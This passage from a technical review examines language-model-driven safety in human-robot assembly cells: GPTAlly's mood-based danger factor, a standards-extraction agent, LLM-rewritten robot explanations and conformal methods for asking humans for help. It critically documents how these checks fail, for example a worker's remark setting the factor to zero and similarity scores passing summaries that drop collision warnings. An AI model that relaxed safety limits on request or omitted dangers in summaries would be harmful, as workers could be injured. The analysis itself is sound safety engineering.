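| 0.29 m from the robot | "Give me the wrench" | Apply the speed and force limits for close work |
| 0.35 m away, blocking the path | "Pick up part" | Refuse, or go around the restricted zone |
| Hand briefly touches the robot | Hand over an object | Look up the contact limits for the hand |
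| 1.01 m away | "Mate the parts" | Work under looser limits |

The project page reports that the system retrieved and applied the right constraints, but it gives no error rates, trial counts or response times.

The first two scenarios are the hardest. In the earlier calculation of the separation distance, the arm could not move toward a person who was closer than 0.49 meters. At 0.29 meters, the cell would therefore have to rely on power and force limiting. The standards give the limits for that, but the force that this arm exerts with a wrench in its gripper has to be measured because a search can't supply it.

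If the vision model misjudges a distance, the planner can retrieve the right rule, apply it correctly and still let the arm move more than twice as fast as it should. By the same calculation, a gap of 1.01 meters allows the arm to approach at about 0.57 m/s, but if the worker is really 0.70 meters away, the limit should be 0.25 m/s. A correct estimate can also go out of date while the language model is writing the plan.

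A missed rule is harder to notice because the language model's written reasoning will look complete without it. Suppose the worker asks for the cover plate, and the search returns the force limit for the hand but not the lower one for the face, because that passage didn't resemble the query closely enough. The model can't apply a limit it never received, so its plan may be too forceful for a worker who leans over the bench.

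The system adds to this risk by cutting the standards into pieces of about 500 tokens, which can put a limit in one piece and its exception in the next. The graph links limits to what they apply to, and a program could follow those links to return every limit for a given way of working. But the project describes a similarity search instead.

Nothing in the design catches either error, because the same model writes the plan and assesses its safety. A separate scanner and safety controller would catch the misjudged distance by slowing or stopping the arm regardless of the plan. They would also limit the harm from a missed rule if an integrator had set the force limits for the most vulnerable body part the arm could reach.

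### GPTAlly: adjusting the limit to the worker's confidence

Bastin (2024), in the master's thesis behind *GPTAlly*, first had GPT-4 judge the danger directly, but the model was too slow. In the final version, a conventional algorithm calculates a danger score from camera measurements. GPT-4 only chooses a factor between 0 and 2 whenever the worker says something about feeling safe. When the arm is moving toward the worker, the score is

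danger = σ(factor × (k₁ × impact + k₂ × closeness))

Impact is a mass multiplied by the relative speed of the person and the robot. Closeness rises as the gripper approaches the nearest part of the body. The constants k₁ and k₂ weight impact and closeness, and the function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The robot stops when the score exceeds 0.8, so a higher factor makes it stop farther from the person. The algorithm lowers the score when the arm is moving away from the person.

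Bastin compared GPT-4's factors for twelve sentences with those chosen by people in an online survey. "I ate noodles yesterday" left the factor at 1.0, and "I am heartbroken" raised it to 1.5. The typical difference between the model and the average participant was 0.144. For two of the sentences, GPT-4's instructions nearly gave it the answer, because they suggested 0.8 for a confident person and 1.2 for one who isn't. The participants' form didn't include those examples.

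Bastin writes that GPT-4 tends to be more cautious than people when a worker is confident. But for eight of the twelve sentences, including four of the five in which the worker was uneasy or afraid, it chose a less cautious factor than the average participant. Agreement with the participants shows only that the model interprets moods much as people do. Neither the participants nor the model had information showing which factor would prevent an injury.

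In the physical tests, a person and a UR5e arm stacked cubes, first on separate sides of a table and then from a shared pile in the middle. In the last task, the robot had to place cubes in the person's hand.

| Factor | Closest approach, separate sides | Time, separate sides | Time, shared pile | Delivery to the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 m | 50 s | 53 s | Finished in 64 s |
| 1.0 | 0.40 m | 60 s | 60 s | Robot got stuck |
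| 1.5 | 0.45 m | 64 s | 64 s | Robot got stuck |

So the factor does what Bastin intended. A confident worker saves about ten seconds in a minute and can take a cube directly from the gripper, while a nervous one gets more space. But Bastin and colleagues report that one person demonstrated all the physical interactions. The 32 people who rated the robot's behavior had only watched videos, so their ratings are weak evidence of how people would react when standing 24 centimeters from a moving gripper.

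The paper also wrongly concludes that at least 75% of the ratings were positive because the 75th percentile was above the neutral score. This shows only that at least a quarter were positive. When participants judged how the robot should retreat from a person, they gave more weight to obeying the person's command than to moving to a safer place. That is a good reason not to let a user's preference set a safety limit.

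Once the robot has stopped, GPT-4 also decides whether the robot should wait, withdraw or go for a different cube. The model followed the user's instructions with an average accuracy of about 80%, but accuracy fell below 50% in some tests. When the instructions contradicted each other, it mostly behaved as though it had received none. Newer models would do better, but Bastin and colleagues sensibly recommend the system for settings where mistakes have minimal consequences.

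### An overconfident worker

One of the twelve sentences was "I feel very confident, give me everything you have". GPT-4 answered with a factor of 0. This was not a hallucination, since the model was following its instruction to grant the maximum to anybody who asked for it. The participants, given the same instruction, chose 0.18 on average.

A factor of 0 removes both impact and closeness from the score, so the score is the same whether the gripper is two meters or two centimeters from the worker's hand. A separate rule in the algorithm raises the alarm when the distance is exactly zero, but by then the robot has hit the person.

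GPTAlly has a module for catching the language model's mistakes. It checks that the cube GPT-4 chose exists and that a withdrawal position lies inside the workspace and away from the person. The module also scales the robot's speed, but it uses the score that the factor has just disabled, and it doesn't check the factor. With the score disabled, the only remaining protection would be outside GPTAlly, such as force limits in the arm's own controller.

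The factor also stays the same until somebody makes another remark about safety. If a trainee takes over at the bench while the confident worker is on break, the confident worker's setting still applies.

A simple fix would let the worker's words raise the factor above 1 but never lower it. The nervous worker would keep the extra space, but the confident one would lose ten seconds a minute and the handover. The integrator could provide the handover separately, as a slow, force-limited mode tested with the actual gripper.

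### The Shanghai agent: a formula written before the robot runs

Huang and colleagues use the language model earlier. They instruct it to act as a senior functional safety expert and give it ISO 13849-1, the standard behind performance levels, along with a description of the cell. The model identifies the top speed, the delay, the braking distance and how well the system must detect its own faults. A procedure inserts the first three into a condition for safe operation:

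d(t) ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

Here d(t) is the current distance between the person and the robot, and v_max is the maximum speed at which they can approach each other. T_stop is the time from taking a camera image to deciding whether to stop, and d_brake is the robot's longest braking distance. The factor of 1.5 is a safety margin. Engineers are supposed to verify the result before the system uses it.

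While the robot is running, two identical small computers evaluate the condition without the language model. Each uses a neural network to find people in the camera images, works out how far away they are and assigns them to one of three zones:

- *Stop zone*: the person is closer than the minimum distance, and the robot brakes to a stop.
- *Warning zone*: the person is slightly farther away, and the robot works at reduced speed.
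- *Safe zone*: the robot runs at full speed.

Huang and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles in three scenes:

| Scene | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| One worker in clear view | 35.0 ms | 57.7 ms |
| One worker, partly hidden | 35.0 ms | 52.6 ms |
| Two or more workers | 39.5 ms | 53.9 ms |

The longest possible delay could be longer than the longest one measured. In the first scene, the slowest image capture, detection and final calculation add up to 75.7 milliseconds. They didn't happen in the same cycle during the test, but they could. Each computer triggers an emergency stop if a cycle exceeds a set time, which is a better safeguard than relying on the longest measured delay.

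### A wrong constant and a missing term

ISO 13849-1 covers control systems in general, so it can't contain the braking distance of a particular arm, and that value has to come from somewhere else. If the language model gives the braking distance as 0.02 meters instead of 0.20, the minimum distance falls from 0.45 to 0.18 meters. Both results use the speeds from the gearbox example and the longest measured delay.

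The second computer doesn't catch the mistake because it uses the same wrong number. The automatic check at the end of the procedure misses it too, since it only covers the requirements for detecting faults. An engineer could find the mistake by looking at the robot maker's data, or by running the arm at full speed, triggering a stop and measuring how far it travels. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the model extracts the right values or how often engineers have to correct it.

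The Shanghai formula itself has a more serious problem, because it counts the worker's movement only during the delay before braking. For the same speeds and delay, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 gives a distance of 1.24 meters, compared with 0.45 here. Most of the difference is the 0.64 meters that the worker can walk while the arm is braking.

Its safety margin is half the braking distance, or 10 centimeters, which is too small to make up for this. The sensor allowances alone in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* come to 12 centimeters. If the worker kept walking and the warning zone had not already slowed the arm, the two would collide about 0.18 seconds after the worker reached the stop zone, with the arm still moving at 0.7 m/s.

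So requiring engineers to verify the result helps only if they verify it well. Still, anyone with the standard's formula and a calculator can find this error before the cell opens. Nobody has a comparable chance to check a limit that a model generates while the worker is already reaching for the plate.

### How far the redundant hardware gets

The two computers are meant to meet Category 3 of ISO 13849-1, under which a single fault must not disable the safety function. The researchers aim for performance level d, which the faster arm at the gearbox station needs. They describe their work as a path toward that level "rather than claiming full certification".

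The researchers deliberately caused four kinds of fault. The system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds, a voltage drop in 38 and a lost signal from the other computer in 52. Detecting a sensor fault took two seconds, because they had set a long threshold to prevent false alarms. Some faults required a restart of about 40 seconds. The other computer continues monitoring during that time, but a second fault could then leave people unprotected.

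These tests don't establish a performance level. Ten thousand cycles of 35 milliseconds take about six minutes, whereas performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Huang and colleagues report how quickly the neural network responds but not how often it fails to detect a person. Two identical computers running the same network may well miss the same half-hidden arm. For this reason, the slides *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) recommend combining redundancy with diversity, such as different training data, sensors and development teams.

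The agent is also supposed to recognize unusual objects and behavior, which was the main reason for using context. This ability was measured by AUC, the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen unusual example as more suspicious than a normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUC averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behavior, but was 0.45 on one object dataset. These tests ran on a separate workstation because the small computers are not yet powerful enough.

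Such scores are too low for a system that decides when it is safe to continue, but they may be good enough for an additional slowdown. If the software detects that a worker seems to be falling, the arm can slow down before the worker enters the stop zone. If it misses the fall, the ordinary distance limit still applies. A false alarm delays work by only a few seconds, but too many would bring back the needless stops that context was supposed to prevent.

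### Choosing between run time and design time

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers the use of AI inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. If a plant relied on the standards planner or GPTAlly to keep people safe, the language model would be inside the safety function. The Shanghai agent uses its language model only for design, but its vision network is part of the safety function and needs its own evidence.

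The technical report also grades how closely AI is involved in safety. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a scale from level A1, where AI makes decisions automatically within a safety system, to level D, where AI is kept separate enough that it cannot affect the safety function. The paper places its own system at level D because the AI shows operators where leaking hydrogen may spread, while a conventional system handles the emergency shutdown. GPTAlly could come close to this arrangement if a separate controller stopped the arm at a distance that remarks could not change.

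The follow-up specification is meant to give more detailed guidance, but the part that contains examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026), was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

When the model sets a limit at design time, the number stays the same, so engineers can compare it with the standard, measure whether the arm stops in time and repeat the test after an update. They can't test every limit a model might choose at run time, because the limit may differ for every sentence and every camera image. The model is no more accurate at design time, however, and a wrong constant may do more damage than a wrong answer at run time because it applies to every movement until somebody corrects it.

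Workers need predictability too. They learn how close they can safely reach by seeing the arm stop in the same place every day. If a remark about feeling confident moves that place by 16 centimeters, a habit that had been safe may lead to a collision the next day.

The model can still respond to context at run time. Egawa and Mariani describe a supervisor that keeps an AI system within a set of safe actions. For safety limits, this set is easy to define as the tested settings that are at least as strict as the normal one. At the gearbox station, the integrator could test the normal zones and larger ones. The model would then select the larger zones if a worker said "I don't like it this close", and the safety controller would enforce them, but a request like "give me everything you have" would leave the zones unchanged.

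If a plant still wants a faster setting for experienced workers, it could rely on a training certificate recorded in the ontology, which is better evidence of skill than confidence is. The faster setting would have to meet the same distance and force limits, because the robot can injure an experienced worker as easily as anyone else.

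## An inspection cell where the robot explains its work and passes doubtful parts to a person

When a robot slows down, changes its plan or leaves a part unfinished, the worker will want to know why. Alberto Olivares-Alarcos and a team from Barcelona and Taiwan studied robot explanations using a laboratory copy of an industrial inspection task. In their February 2026 paper, *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, an ontology supplies the facts and a language model rewords them.

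A tray holds 12 metal cases for solid-state drives, and a robot and a person check their surfaces for damage. The robot photographs a case, and a detection model classifies it as damaged or correct. If the model's confidence is below a threshold, the robot leaves the case to the person and reports this on a screen.

This arrangement can catch a mistake only when the model's confidence is low. If the model classifies a damaged case as fine with high confidence, nobody checks it. A higher confidence threshold sends more cases to the person, which takes more time. The team changed the threshold only to make the runs differ, so the study provides no statistical guarantee about how many damaged cases get through.

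### Measuring each run

The robot and one person completed the tray 18 times, with the person varying the order of the work. The first step of the method is to measure three properties of each run:

- *Number of tasks*: all inspections by the robot or the person. There are at least 12, and more if the person has to look at a case again.
- *Time*: how long the whole tray takes.
- *Cost*: the number of times the robot was in doubt.

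A run is rated as worse when the robot reports more doubts, which penalizes it for asking for help, and none of the three properties records whether the verdicts were right. With a low enough threshold, the robot would never ask and would probably finish sooner, with fewer inspections and no doubts. The run would then be rated as better even if a damaged case had passed. A plant could correct this by having a person re-inspect a sample of the accepted cases and adding the errors to the list of properties.

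### Typical and atypical runs

The second step classifies each property of a run as typical or atypical. A value is typical if it lies in the shortest interval that holds at least 68% of all the values. (In a normal distribution, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.)

Suppose ten covers at the gearbox station took 60, 81, 83, 84, 86, 88, 90, 93, 110 and 140 seconds. The interval has to hold seven of the ten values, because 68% of ten is 6.8. A program sorts the values and compares every group of seven neighbors:

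| Seven neighboring values | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 81 to 93 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 83 to 110 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 84 to 140 seconds | 56 seconds |

The shortest interval is 81 to 93 seconds, so the runs of 60, 110 and 140 seconds are atypical. A screw may have jammed in the two slow runs. The 60-second run is also worth checking, because somebody may have left out a screw.

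The team chose this method because nobody has to set limits in advance. But it measures only how common a value is, so if the worker left out a screw on most covers, the short times would count as typical.

A run counts as typical only if all three of its properties are typical. With 18 runs, each interval must hold at least 13 values, so up to five runs can be atypical on each property. If each property ruled out a different five runs, 15 of the 18 would be atypical, and a worker would learn very little from the label.

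### OCRA, the ontology behind the accounts

The third step retrieves an account of how two runs differ. It builds on OCRA, the ontology for collaborative robots that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues published in 2022. In OCRA, a collaboration requires at least two agents who share a goal and a plan and interact while carrying out the plan. In a plan adaptation, an agent keeps its goal but changes its plan partway through because of the current or expected situation.

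The researchers tried OCRA on a task in which a robot and a person filled a tray with tokens. In one run, the person filled compartment 19 while the robot was on its way there, and the robot went to compartment 4 instead. When the researchers queried the ontology for the cause, the result was that compartment 19 had no capacity left.

OCRA can also record the risk of a collaboration. In the tray task, software calculated how soon the gripper and the person's hand would collide if both kept moving as they were. The risk was low if they would not collide, high if the time to collision was below a threshold, and medium otherwise. The robot showed the risk level with colored lights and stopped when the risk was high.

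### Contrastive accounts

A contrastive explanation says why one thing happened, or is better, rather than another. The inspection study produces its contrastive explanations with ACXON, an algorithm presented in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) and based on an extended version of OCRA. The original OCRA could record that one plan was better than another but had no rule for deciding which was better. In the extended version, a plan is better if its cost, time and number of tasks are all lower. If some are lower and others higher, neither plan is classed as better.

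ACXON collects facts about two plans at one of three levels of detail:

1. How the plans compare, such as that plan X is faster than plan Y.
2. Also the tasks and properties of each plan.
3. Also facts about those tasks and properties, such as the actual times.

It then deletes the facts that both plans share and joins the rest into sentences with words such as "and" and "while". The result matches the ontology but is tiring to read. For example, one account starts with "'Plan X' is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". ACXON's accounts are also long, although an older algorithm that described each plan separately wrote about three times as much at the most detailed level.

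### Shortening the accounts

In the last step, a language model rewrites the account. The inspection team used the small open-weight model gpt-oss:20b and instructed it to make the text shorter and easier while keeping its meaning. The 18 runs form 153 pairs, and the model rewrote the account of each pair at all three levels. The averages were:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
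| Words before | 28 | 741.7 | 1,788.6 |
| Words after | 18.7 | 104.7 | 131.8 |
| Readability before | 87.0 | 67.6 | 48.2 |
| Readability after | 86.3 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| Similarity to the original | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The readability score rises as words and sentences get shorter. At the most detailed level, a worker would need about 12 minutes to listen to the original account and less than a minute for the new one. This matters because a worker at a workbench is unlikely to listen for 12 minutes. Each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to produce, which is acceptable after a run but slow for a conversation.

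In one rewrite that failed badly, the model turned a 4,876-word account into 941 words of bullet points, and the readability score fell from −18 to −147. The researchers advise anyone using the method to read the explanations for their own task and adjust the instructions.

In the paper's main example, plan X took 28.20 time units, with 12 inspections and no doubts. Plan Y took 40.35, with 18 inspections and three doubts. By the study's definition, the three doubts account for only three of the six extra inspections, and the paper does not explain the other three. The explanations also compare whole runs, whereas a worker checking one doubtful case mainly needs to know where to look. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a cell that shows this by marking each suspicious region on the operator's screen.

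The team also tested a follow-up request to shorten the explanation further. At the most detailed level, the average length fell from 121 to 61 words. In the printed example, the first rewrite describes plan X as typical and plan Y as atypical. The shorter one keeps the remark about plan X but drops the one about plan Y, the remark that might prompt somebody to find out what went wrong.

### Opposite meanings with the same score

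The researchers conclude that the rewrites preserve the meaning of the accounts. Their evidence is the similarity score, which averaged above 0.7 at every level before the follow-up request. To calculate it, a program counts how often each word occurs in the two texts, leaving out very common words such as "and". It treats each set of counts as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

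similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means that both texts use the same words in the same proportions, regardless of word order. In the paper's example of a rewrite, "Plan X" and "Plan Y" each occur three times, so if the model had swapped the two names throughout, every statement would be false but the score would be the same. The same is true of a text in which "faster" and "slower" are swapped.

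Suppose the gearbox station adds OCRA's collision risk to the properties of a plan. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues mention the risk of injury as a property that others could add. In plan_A, the arm starts tightening while the worker still has a hand on the plate. In plan_B, it waits. The account from the ontology reads:

*plan_A is faster than plan_B. plan_A takes 48 seconds, while plan_B takes 61 seconds. plan_A has high collision risk, while plan_B has low collision risk.*

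Three possible summaries would score as follows:

| Summary | Similarity |
|---|---|
| plan_A is faster than plan_B but has high collision risk. | 0.78 |
| plan_A is faster than plan_B and has low collision risk. | 0.78 |
| plan_A takes 48 seconds and plan_B takes 61 seconds, so plan_A is faster. | 0.80 |

The correct warning and the false reassurance get the same score, and the summary that leaves out the danger gets the highest. A worker who reads the third summary would choose plan_A without learning that it puts a hand next to the driver.

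A more advanced similarity measure would not necessarily help. Many systems compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that used embeddings to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning, and it caught none of 56 such changes. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96. In Frias's small collections of examples, reversed instructions shared far more words with the original than faithful rewordings did, because reversing an instruction often takes one word and a faithful rewording may replace nearly all of them.

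The study shows that the rewrites were shorter and easier to read, but its score cannot show that they were accurate. No workers judged the rewrites. A study with workers would also have to test whether they rely too readily on a fluent explanation.

### What models leave out

A better measure would test each fact separately. In *Cross-Examination Framework*, Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions from a source text and try to answer them from the summary, then write questions from the summary and try to answer them from the source. Summaries of news articles contained almost nothing that could not be confirmed from the source, with scores above 98.6%. They covered only 42% to 59% of the questions drawn from the source, but a summary is meant to leave things out. When gpt-oss-20b, the model from the inspection study, wrote clinical notes from conversations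 between doctor and patient, the notes covered 97% of the questions.

Other tests asked models to put every fact from a small knowledge graph into words. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found missing facts in at most 0.5% of the texts by models with more than 100 billion parameters, and in 7% to 10% of those by the smallest models. Those figures combine four languages, including one that the small models could barely write. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose. No input had more than nine facts, while ACXON's most detailed accounts averaged 91 facts in its own tests.

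Models sometimes also replace an unusual fact with a more plausible one. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately gave Llama 4 Scout a false date for a 17th-century battle, and the model wrote the correct date even though it had been told to keep every value. Such substitutions had little effect on the averages. But an inspection report exists largely to record unusual values, and a model that replaced one with the usual value would make a faulty part look normal.

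### Checking an explanation against the ontology

A checker for the gearbox station would first need to know which facts no explanation may omit. An engineer could mark these in the ontology: any collision risk above low, any atypical run and any part still waiting for a person. Before the worker sees a summary, a program would then do the following:

1. Query the ontology for all marked facts about the two plans. Here it finds that plan_A has high collision risk.
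2. Look for each of these facts in the summary. The third summary in the table fails because it does not mention the risk.
3. Turn each statement in the summary into a triple and compare it with the ontology. The second summary fails because the ontology records the risk of plan_A as high.
4. Return a failed summary to the model with the missing or wrong fact, or show the worker the original account.

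The query has to go to the ontology, not to ACXON's account, because ACXON deletes facts that both plans share. If both plans have high collision risk, the language model never receives that fact, and its summary could match the account perfectly without mentioning the danger.

The check also has to catch both false statements and omitted facts. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) describes a method that extracts triples from both the source and the model's text, then compares each triple in the text with its closest matches in the source. This can expose a false statement but not an omission, because an omitted fact leaves no triple in the text to compare. The evaluation instructions in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) check for omissions by going through the source triples one at a time.

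A language model that does the comparing will make mistakes of its own. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared two such judges with human labels on 220 texts. The judges detected contradictions and reproduced the human labels for omitted facts, but did not detect unsupported additions. A summary with an invented reassurance, such as that the worker has plenty of time to withdraw the hand, could therefore pass. The choice of judge also matters. On Kochelka and colleagues' held-out test sample, one judge gave the same score as a person 71% of the time and another 48%.

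A plant can avoid most of these problems by not using a language model for the marked facts. Ordinary software can fill in a fixed sentence from the ontology and show it above the summary: "Warning: in plan_A, the driver turns while your hand may be on the plate." The model's text would still need checking for statements that contradict the warning, but the model could no longer leave the warning out.

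## Deciding when a person must approve: robots that ask for help

The inspection robot refers a case to a person when its detection model has low confidence. A person must make some other decisions regardless of the software's confidence. At the gearbox station, these include restarting the arm after a protective stop, raising a speed limit and starting on a product that nobody has assembled there before.

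Authority should not shift to the robot as its information improves and its doubt shrinks. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which the person or the robot takes the lead depending on whose information is more reliable at that moment. But a worker who has just reached under the plate for a dropped screw should decide when the arm restarts, even if no sensor detects an obstruction. The worker would suffer the injury and may know something that no sensor in the cell measures.

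### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

Language models rarely ask questions unprompted. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions to place pieces, and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in 6.2% of turns with images and 8.8% of turns with text. Some robot designs therefore add a rule outside the model for when the robot should ask.

An influential one is KnowNo, from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It works as follows:

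1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses.

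The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known error rate. It needs N calibration examples with known correct answers. For each example, the software subtracts the score of the correct option from 1, so the result is high when the model gave the right answer little probability. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

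k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the error rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If that result is q, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q.

The correct option is then among those kept with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This assumes that the examples and the new instruction are independent draws from the same range of situations. The new instruction's own result is then equally likely to fall in any of N + 1 positions, and at least a share 1 − ε of those positions lie within the cutoff. (With one fixed set of examples, the error rate can be somewhat higher by chance, so Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a slightly stricter cutoff.)

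Suppose the gearbox station stocks two cover screws that differ only in length, 16 and 20 millimeters. An engineer collects 19 examples and accepts an error rate of 10%, so k is 18. If the 18th result is 0.75, the cutoff is 0.25. The model then scores two requests:

| Option | "Fetch a cover screw" | "Fetch a long cover screw" |
|---|---|---|
| 16 mm screw | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 20 mm screw | 0.41 | 0.93 |
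| Cover plate | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Driver | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Not listed | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The robot asks about the first request and acts on the second. The question is worth the interruption because a screw that is too long can hit the bottom of its hole before it clamps the cover. The torque sensor would then register a tight screw even though the cover is loose.

### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with deliberately ambiguous instructions. One robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and a mobile robot moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen.

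| | Food sorting | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Chose a correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Completed the task with no help | 38% | 51% |
| Asked for help | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |

Asking for help roughly doubled the robot's success rate in food sorting. But the robot needed help at least once in 92% of the trials, which would be tiresome over a batch of forty gearboxes. With a simpler rule, which added up the model's scores without calibrating them, the robot asked even more often and succeeded at about the same rate. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) notes that every question takes up a person's attention and interrupts the work.

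The guarantee holds even with a weak model. A weaker model gives lower scores to correct answers, so the cutoff falls, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, the help rate in the kitchen tasks rose from 67% to 86%. With a current model, the robot should ask far fewer questions.

In the kitchen, the robot missed its 85% target even though it chose enough correct plans, because it could not always carry them out. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, that the description of the scene is complete, and that the person answers correctly. It does not account for a worker in a hurry who taps the wrong screw on the screen.

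### Handing over when no option works

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Their robot generates ten possible movements, a learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a model that reads images and text describes the results in words. The model compares these descriptions with the instruction. If several movements remain plausible, the robot asks a question. If the only remaining option is "none of the above", a person takes over the arm by remote control, and the robot learns from the correction.

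People intervened in 6% of the steps on average when the robot had to put a cup in a bin, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. For inserting a table leg, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26% respectively. The small difference between 5% and 6% understates the benefit over having a person watch, because the measure leaves out the time spent watching.

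Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate the robot's cutoff for asking for help on whole tasks instead of single choices. They run a simulated robot with many cutoffs and count the failed tasks. Among the cutoffs with convincingly few failures, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help. The robot met its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings, although the targets were only 35% to 80%. Their method averaged 72.0% success, compared with 65.5% when the robot asked equally often but at random moments, so the timing of the requests matters.

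The "expert" that answered these requests was another trained control program. Unlike a person, it never got tired or misread a question. The robot could consult it at almost half of all decision points, which is more often than a worker would tolerate.

### Why the guarantee lapses

If the plant introduces variant C, with a third screw length, or a new shift says "bolt" instead of "screw", the new requests no longer come from the same range of situations as the examples. Their results are then no longer equally likely to fall in any position, but the software still produces sets of options that look as reliable as before. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on motion planning, states that such guarantees "collapse" when the environment changes.

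Calibration can fail even when the task stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small language models so that their sets of possible answers to exam questions would include the right one 90% of the time. They then changed only the models' numerical precision and temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. After that, the sets contained the right answer 63.9% of the time on average. An IT department could therefore invalidate a robot's calibration just by compressing its language model to save memory.

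Recalibrating does not take very long. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 examples for single-step tasks, and four hours for tasks with several steps. Liu and colleagues recalibrate after every update to the robot's memory, since new memories change how it acts. But somebody has to notice when conditions have changed, so a person should authorize each new product, model or setting before the robot relies on the old cutoff.

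### Counting harm as well as errors

KnowNo counts all errors equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong screw or turns the screwdriver against a worker's finger. A robot could therefore meet its target success rate of 85% even if every remaining error injured someone.

*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for software that operates phone apps, limits harmful actions instead. Each calibration example records whether a proposed action would have done harm. With 399 examples and a limit of 1%, the cutoff may let through at most three harmful actions among those examples. The paper presents the limit as a share of the actions the software takes on its own, but the formula divides by all proposed actions. If the software takes only a fifth of the proposed actions on its own, up to 5% of that fifth could be harmful. The formula also counts minor and serious harms equally.

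Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, gives each kind of mistake its own cost. The software estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and then picks the response with the lowest expected cost:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose "tighten screw_3" has a 92% probability of being clear, 2% of being ambiguous, 1% of being infeasible and 5% of being unsafe. Executing it has an expected loss of 1.13, asking 1.03 and refusing 3.74, so the robot asks. KnowNo would probably execute it, since only one action fits the words.

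But the robot would execute the command if the probability of "unsafe" were 4% and that of "clear" 93%. A one-in-25 chance of injury is far too high for a driver next to a hand. Derner describes the costs as a preference that the operator can change without retraining. When an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it if the risk is below 1/(u − 1), where u is the cost of executing an unsafe instruction. Setting u to 10,001 would lower the acceptable risk to one in 10,000. But the estimated probabilities would have to be accurate at that level, and Derner fitted them to 432 household instructions.

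One of the test settings was an assembly cell with a collaborative arm and ten safety rules, where "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous because the cell stocks three types of bolt. Across the household instructions, this cell and a delivery robot, the software executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. This is encouraging, but software that executes 2% of unsafe instructions could still get this result by luck. Its cost was significantly lower than that of the prompts and the unguarded agent in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 comparisons for the cell and the delivery robot. The tests covered decisions about written instructions and did not involve moving a robot.

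Small error rates require many examples. With 400 examples, KnowNo's formula cannot guarantee an error rate below about 0.25% unless the robot keeps every option and so always asks for help. Conformal prediction can reach lower error rates with more data. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses it to predict where a person near a robot will move, and the prediction missed the person's position in 1.6 of 10,000 cases. Assuming that someone is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour, the paper calculates fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Nobody has comparable data on what workers mean by their requests, for example when they ask for a screw.

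### Levels of automation and a decision table

A lower error rate would still not settle who may restart the arm. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens provide a widely used scale for dividing decisions between people and computers:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one |
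| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
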